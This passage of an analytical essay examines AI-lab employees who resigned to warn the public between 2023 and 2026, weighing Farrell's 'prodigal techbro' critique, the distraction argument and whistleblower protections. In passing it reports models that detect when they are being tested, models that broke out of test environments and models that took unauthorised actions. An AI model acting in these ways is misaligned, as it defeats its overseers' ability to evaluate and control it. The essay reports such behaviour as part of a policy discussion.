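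Futures Garden's undated primer also applies Farrell's phrase to Harris directly, under the heading "The prodigal tech-bro pipeline". It seems to be the only source in the AI debate to do so, and nobody appears to have applied the phrase to Hinton. The primer goes beyond Farrell by claiming that the pattern is "not accidental", because an industry that wants to look capable of self-criticism gains from promoting its own former members. It offers no evidence that any company promoted Harris, and Zuckerberg's retort suggests that at least one company did not welcome his criticism.

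### The distraction argument

Farrell thought that insiders crowd out other speakers, but critics in the AI debate more often complain that one topic crowds out another. Whittaker said that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the handful of corporations that control AI. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in the scholarly reply *Big bang, low bar*, likewise told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

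Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from articles in the press. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they advocate self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
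- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute both the investment and the alarm to ChatGPT. They say executives have always been prominent in policy, usually playing down risks, as the tobacco industry did. They find little sign that companies prefer to discuss the distant future, and point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable". On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one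 on catastrophic risk.

They reject the second premise because attention and money are not always zero-sum. More investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk, and rules for present systems may also reduce future dangers. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might reduce present harms but not the risk of losing control of AI.

Their reply is strongest against the claim about investment, because the critics had shown no causal link. Their other arguments are weaker. One executive's apology is little evidence of how companies usually frame the debate, and the bill could still have taken up time that legislators might have spent on other harms, even though Newsom vetoed it. Uuk also has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

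Even if warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the distraction argument does not address. If AI might really escape human control, some attention should move to that danger, even if the people working on present harms then receive less. Hinton assumes this in his answer to Tapper.

### What researchers have measured

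Public concern, press attention and funding are separate things. A reader may worry equally about bias and extinction while newspapers write mostly about extinction, and a foundation may fund work on either one regardless of public opinion. Researchers have tested the warnings' effect on public concern fairly well.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed more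 in content than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the third study, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

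One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest study found an increase of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, though a small distracting effect remains possible.

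These experiments tested the effect of seeing five headlines once, not years of coverage. The ratings also let people score every danger highly, whereas editors and funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study, have limited space and money and must choose. On press coverage and funding, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found steady or growing Google searches for AI ethics and continued funding for organisations in the field. They call its evidence suggestive, which seems right because searches measure public interest more than press coverage, and organisations that still have funding might have had more without the competition.

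None of this tests Farrell's claim about speakers. The coverage of Hinton in May 2023 offers a little evidence, but it is mixed. Within days, his departure prompted Tapper's question about Gebru, the Associated Press interview with Mitchell and the Fast Company interview with Whittaker. His critics got some attention that they might not otherwise have had that week, but they got it as commentators on him. A proper test would count who was quoted on AI before and after his departure, and nobody seems to have published one.

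### Who pays for dissent

Evidence on the risks of speaking up is better, though still limited. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The interviewees described companies that announced ethical principles but gave the staff responsible for them little authority. They said product launches took priority, managers asked for fairness measurements that were hard to produce, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on.

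Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk. An interviewee called Dave in the study, a white man who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Many participants said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many cited Gebru as proof. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said the people most committed to the work had often faced discrimination themselves.

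These accounts support Whittaker's point about who bears the risk and Hinton's remark that it is easier to speak after leaving. They also show why his advice is of limited use to others. A famous scientist of 75 can leave and expect journalists to call, while a junior researcher who leaves may lose both an income and any influence over the product.

The study cannot show how often companies punish dissent. It has no comparison group, and most of its evidence concerns risks people perceived, not careers the researchers followed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those with the most to lose may be missing. One of the four authors worked at Google's research division. Ali and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers and warn against relying on individuals instead of collective action. Whittaker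 wanted something similar from Hinton while he was still at Google.

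## AI-lab employees who resigned to warn the public, 2024 to 2026

Hinton was 75, wealthy and famous when he left Google. Most AI employees who later resigned with public warnings were much less well known, and several had been hired to make AI safe.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024. They had run its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to Fortune (2024), the team lasted less than a year and never received the resources OpenAI had promised it. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns and to stop using contracts to silence critics. Hinton endorsed the letter, giving dissenting employees the kind of support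 that, according to Whittaker, he had withheld at Google.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a week. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a request for the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

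Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind became public the same month. He was a safety researcher but left over a military contract. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to behave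 as responsibly as they would.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon was the most junior of these former employees and reached by far the largest audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post, about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours, and more than 100 million for Coxon's within days. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put Coxon's at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times Leike's.

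All three were insiders with a similar message, so insider status alone can't explain the difference. If seniority explained it, the order would be reversed. But the comparison doesn't refute Farrell's complaint, because it includes no outsider. An activist who posted the same words might have reached a few thousand people.

Three Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly backed their former colleague Coxon's account. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports no similar public support from colleagues for Leike or Sharma.

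Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing, since a public already angry with AI companies may have been readier to listen to someone who had just resigned from one. Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of chips that AI runs on, became a majority view in the United States in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. The explanation is plausible, but the polls measured worries about electricity and local building, not extinction, and Lichtenberg inferred the link between the two.

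He also describes an "availability cascade", a theory of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. By that theory, an early boost from an algorithm or a few large accounts could have determined how large Coxon's audience became. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of his audience doesn't show whether he is right.

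If the timing explanation is correct, people who had campaigned against data centres in their own towns helped build Coxon's audience. He seems to have a low opinion of their reasons. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that when he spoke at Stanford with the political scientist Rob Reich on 9 November, he said most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. Farrell wanted returning insiders to sit at the back and learn from people like these campaigners.

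### Farrell's conditions applied to four leavers

Nobody seems to have called Leike, Sharma, Turner or Coxon a prodigal techbro. None of them was an executive of the kind Farrell described, although Leike and Sharma led teams. Her conditions are still useful for comparing them.

Coxon comes closest to giving up money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Others dispute his dates. The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, cites a report that he was there for about six weeks, in which case his shares were further from vesting. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, the other company he accuses, so he has not given up everything he earned from the industry, and his repentance is incomplete by the Catholic rule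 that one of Farrell's commenters recalled.

Hardly anyone had heard of him before he resigned, so he gave up no standing. His widely quoted statements also lack the admission of specific harm that Farrell asks for. He says "they are racing" towards superintelligence, though his own job for three years was to make the models more capable.

Coxon's exchange with Reich is close to the monologue Farrell wrote for her imaginary techbro, who wants engineers back in charge. Coxon had been urging people to put pressure on governments, but he called political activism "kind of cringe" and said it was a shame to have to do it. Reich asked whether he would prefer that a benevolent technocrat solve all the problems. "Yeah, ideally," Coxon said. "But it looks like we have to do it." In context, he is accepting democratic politics without enthusiasm, though he shows little interest in what experienced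 campaigners could teach him.

Turner did more to oppose his employer's contracts before he left. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he dates his campaign to January 2026, when officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. He first tried to stop Google selling cloud services to the department's supply chain, then spent months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, and resigned when that failed. Whittaker had said that speaking up after leaving was less effective than refusing the work from inside, and Turner at least tried to stop the work from inside first. Since he opposed the Pentagon contract throughout, it makes little sense to ask him to repent of it. A stricter reader of Farrell might ask why he joined a company that had already fought its own staff over Project Maven.

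Sharma seems to have given up the most status, because he planned to study poetry and stay out of public view for a time. But the public may lose information when someone who resigns is that modest. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked his letter as "moral clarity through extreme vagueposting", and readers would have learned little from the letter about what had gone wrong at Anthropic.

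Leike gave up less, and within weeks he was working on the same problem at Anthropic. By Farrell's conditions that counts against him, because leaving turned out to be a good career move. But he had complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety research, and the obvious response for a safety researcher was to continue the research elsewhere. Farrell's conditions suit someone who wants to become a public critic, but they barely apply to someone who still believes in the work and has lost faith only in one employer.

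### People who were afraid before they joined

The parable of the prodigal son depends on a change of heart. Many of the people who left AI companies after 2023 had no such change, because they already feared AI when they joined.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, accuses Coxon of being a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry with his mind made up and chose his moment to leave. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.) Goertzel connects Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often rank AI among the greatest dangers. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from the movement's funds.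 In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people who want to improve the long-term future. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

The scholarship, if Coxon received it, is fair evidence that he cared about the distant future before he worked on large models. The fellowship is much weaker evidence. Neither shows that anyone planned the resignation with him, and he could have had an early interest in AI risk and still been alarmed later by what he saw. He told Axios that he quit because models now detect when researchers are testing them, and because of the pressure to win. Goertzel grants that his fear "seems heartfelt".

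Goertzel thinks the press was wrong to portray Coxon as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Goertzel may be right. But if Coxon was worried all along, Farrell's question about why he noticed so late no longer applies, and the harder question is why he helped build something he thought might kill everyone.

The usual justification for working at an AI company is that careful people should be involved in its decisions. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, advised people for years to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. Leike, Sharma and Turner can make this argument fairly easily, because their work was meant to make AI safer. Someone could still object that a well-regarded safety team makes a company more attractive to recruits and regulators, but that harm is indirect.

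The answer is harder for Coxon to give. Pretraining makes models more powerful, so by his own account of the danger he was speeding up the race. He could say, as Hinton did, that somebody else would have done the job, but Anthropic justifies itself in much the same way. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and Coxon rejects that argument when Anthropic uses it. He would need to explain why it excuses an employee but not the company. One possible explanation is that his three years inside gave his warning its force and that the warning will do more good than his research did harm, though nobody can check that yet.

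At Stanford, Reich asked Coxon what career advice he had for students. Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year left to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own improvement. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us."

This also changes Farrell's argument about moral hazard. The insiders in her essay mostly joined before anyone could expect easy forgiveness, but someone who joined OpenAI around 2023 had seen how the public received Harris and Hinton and could reasonably expect an audience after leaving. Nothing suggests Coxon reasoned this way, and someone who wanted both the money and the praise would have waited two more months. Still, the plan 80,000 Hours recommended, to join now and make up for it later, has the same structure as the one Farrell feared, though it is motivated by good intentions rather than greed.

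### What the leavers and the politicians propose

Farrell complained that insiders want only mild reforms. On 10 September a columnist in Fortune (2026) asked what anyone was supposed to do about Coxon's warning. By November Coxon had proposed that no more than 5 per cent of AI computing power go to training new models, and that chips be monitored to check what they are computing. An international agency modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, or an existing body, would enforce the limit. He also wants more research on alignment (making AI follow human values) and wants companies to release models in small steps.

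Under a 5 per cent limit, a company that now uses half its chips for training would have to cut its training to a tenth of the present level. But because the limit is a share of the total, a company with ten times as many chips could train as much as before. The proposal would therefore slow development only as long as the supply of chips grew slowly.

Those who stayed in the industry ask for less. The employees who signed the July letter wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not demand one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposals go well beyond the slight adjustment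 of incentives that Farrell's imaginary techbro had in mind, but they would leave the same companies building the same technology.

The claim about mild remedies is therefore wrong about Coxon and partly right about the people still in charge. Part of the older criticism does apply to Coxon. Tarnoff and Weigel objected in 2018 that reformers from the industry ignored who owned the platforms, and Coxon's proposals, as Grayson reports them, limit how fast companies may go but do not address who owns them. When the head of Stanford's computer science department asked whether companies could measure the unemployment a model would cause before releasing it, Coxon said this was hard and recommended gradual releases.

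Within about 48 hours of his post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. That month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to a November report in Reason. The bill has not become law.

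Coxon can't be credited with all this, because the July letter, the data-centre protests and the models that had broken out of test environments came first. Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. No former insider can yet claim credit for a restriction on that scale. Coxon told Grayson that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

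### Gebru and Turner in 2026

In September 2026, Gebru was still arguing that the doom talk is a distraction, and WIRED reported her view under a headline saying it is "meant to distract us". The same month, Tenbarge replied to Coxon and promised her readers the story of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

The words "meant to" make this a claim about motives, which is stronger than saying that warnings happen to draw attention away from present harms. Companies certainly had something to gain. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well pay more for a technology they believe could overpower humanity. Coxon lost shares, which is good evidence against the charge that he was paid to frighten people, but his former employer could still have benefited from that fear. A 5 per cent limit on training would hurt both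 companies badly, though, and someone trying to help them would hardly have proposed it.

Turner's case fits the argument even less well. He worked on AI safety, which critics accuse of neglecting present harms for imagined ones, but he resigned over surveillance and weapons. Writing as turntrout on Substack, he says the most painful part of his campaign was watching "AI ethics leaders do nothing" while powerful ethicists and institutions chose silence.

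In 2023 Mitchell and Whittaker had said much the same about Hinton. Each side has now accused the other of staying quiet while an employee took risks over something the other side claims to care about. Turner's complaint is first-hand evidence about the people he approached, but extending it to the whole field would be unfair, since Whittaker had organised against a Pentagon contract at Google years before he did. The distraction argument also overgeneralises when it treats everyone who worries about extinction as one group. Turner and Gebru disagree about which danger is greatest, but both would presumably support a rule against using AI for mass surveillance.

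### The price of leaving and the price of speaking

Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he left early, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. The loss still shows that he was serious. OpenAI, by contrast, once penalised criticism itself. Until May 2024, according to The Information, it required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and whose work Coxon hopes to emulate, refused to sign and expected to lose his. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public. This is one of the clearest cases of former employees changing how an AI company behaves, although the change concerned only its treatment of former employees.

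Formal protection has improved since then. American law forbids companies from retaliating against staff who report wrongdoing, and both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 contain protections for people in AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted whistleblowing policies, though they and other companies lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's first published policy offered few specific guarantees. Complaints went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Most staff could be dismissed at will and lose large future payouts.

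Such rules would do little for someone like Coxon. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His concern was about the company's future, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something that has already happened.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, supports employees of leading AI companies who are worried about what they see, some of whom need advice before they need a lawyer. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz told Koch that he had wanted such help when he thought OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4 was too small and too weak. None existed, so he turned to friends. One person's story can't show how often companies punish people who complain, and there seems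 to be no published count.

Employees appear to have some influence as a group. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions, partly in response to the concerns behind the July letter. Yet OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Coxon argues that the companies give "lip service" to slowing down so that their staff do not leave en masse. If he is right, the threat of resignation has so far affected executives' statements more than their actions.

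The risk of speaking also depends on what a person says. Hubinger, Marks and Benton endorsed Coxon's warning while still employed at Anthropic, and within days their chief executive had largely agreed with it. Turner spent months asking Google to give up the terms of a particular contract, without success.
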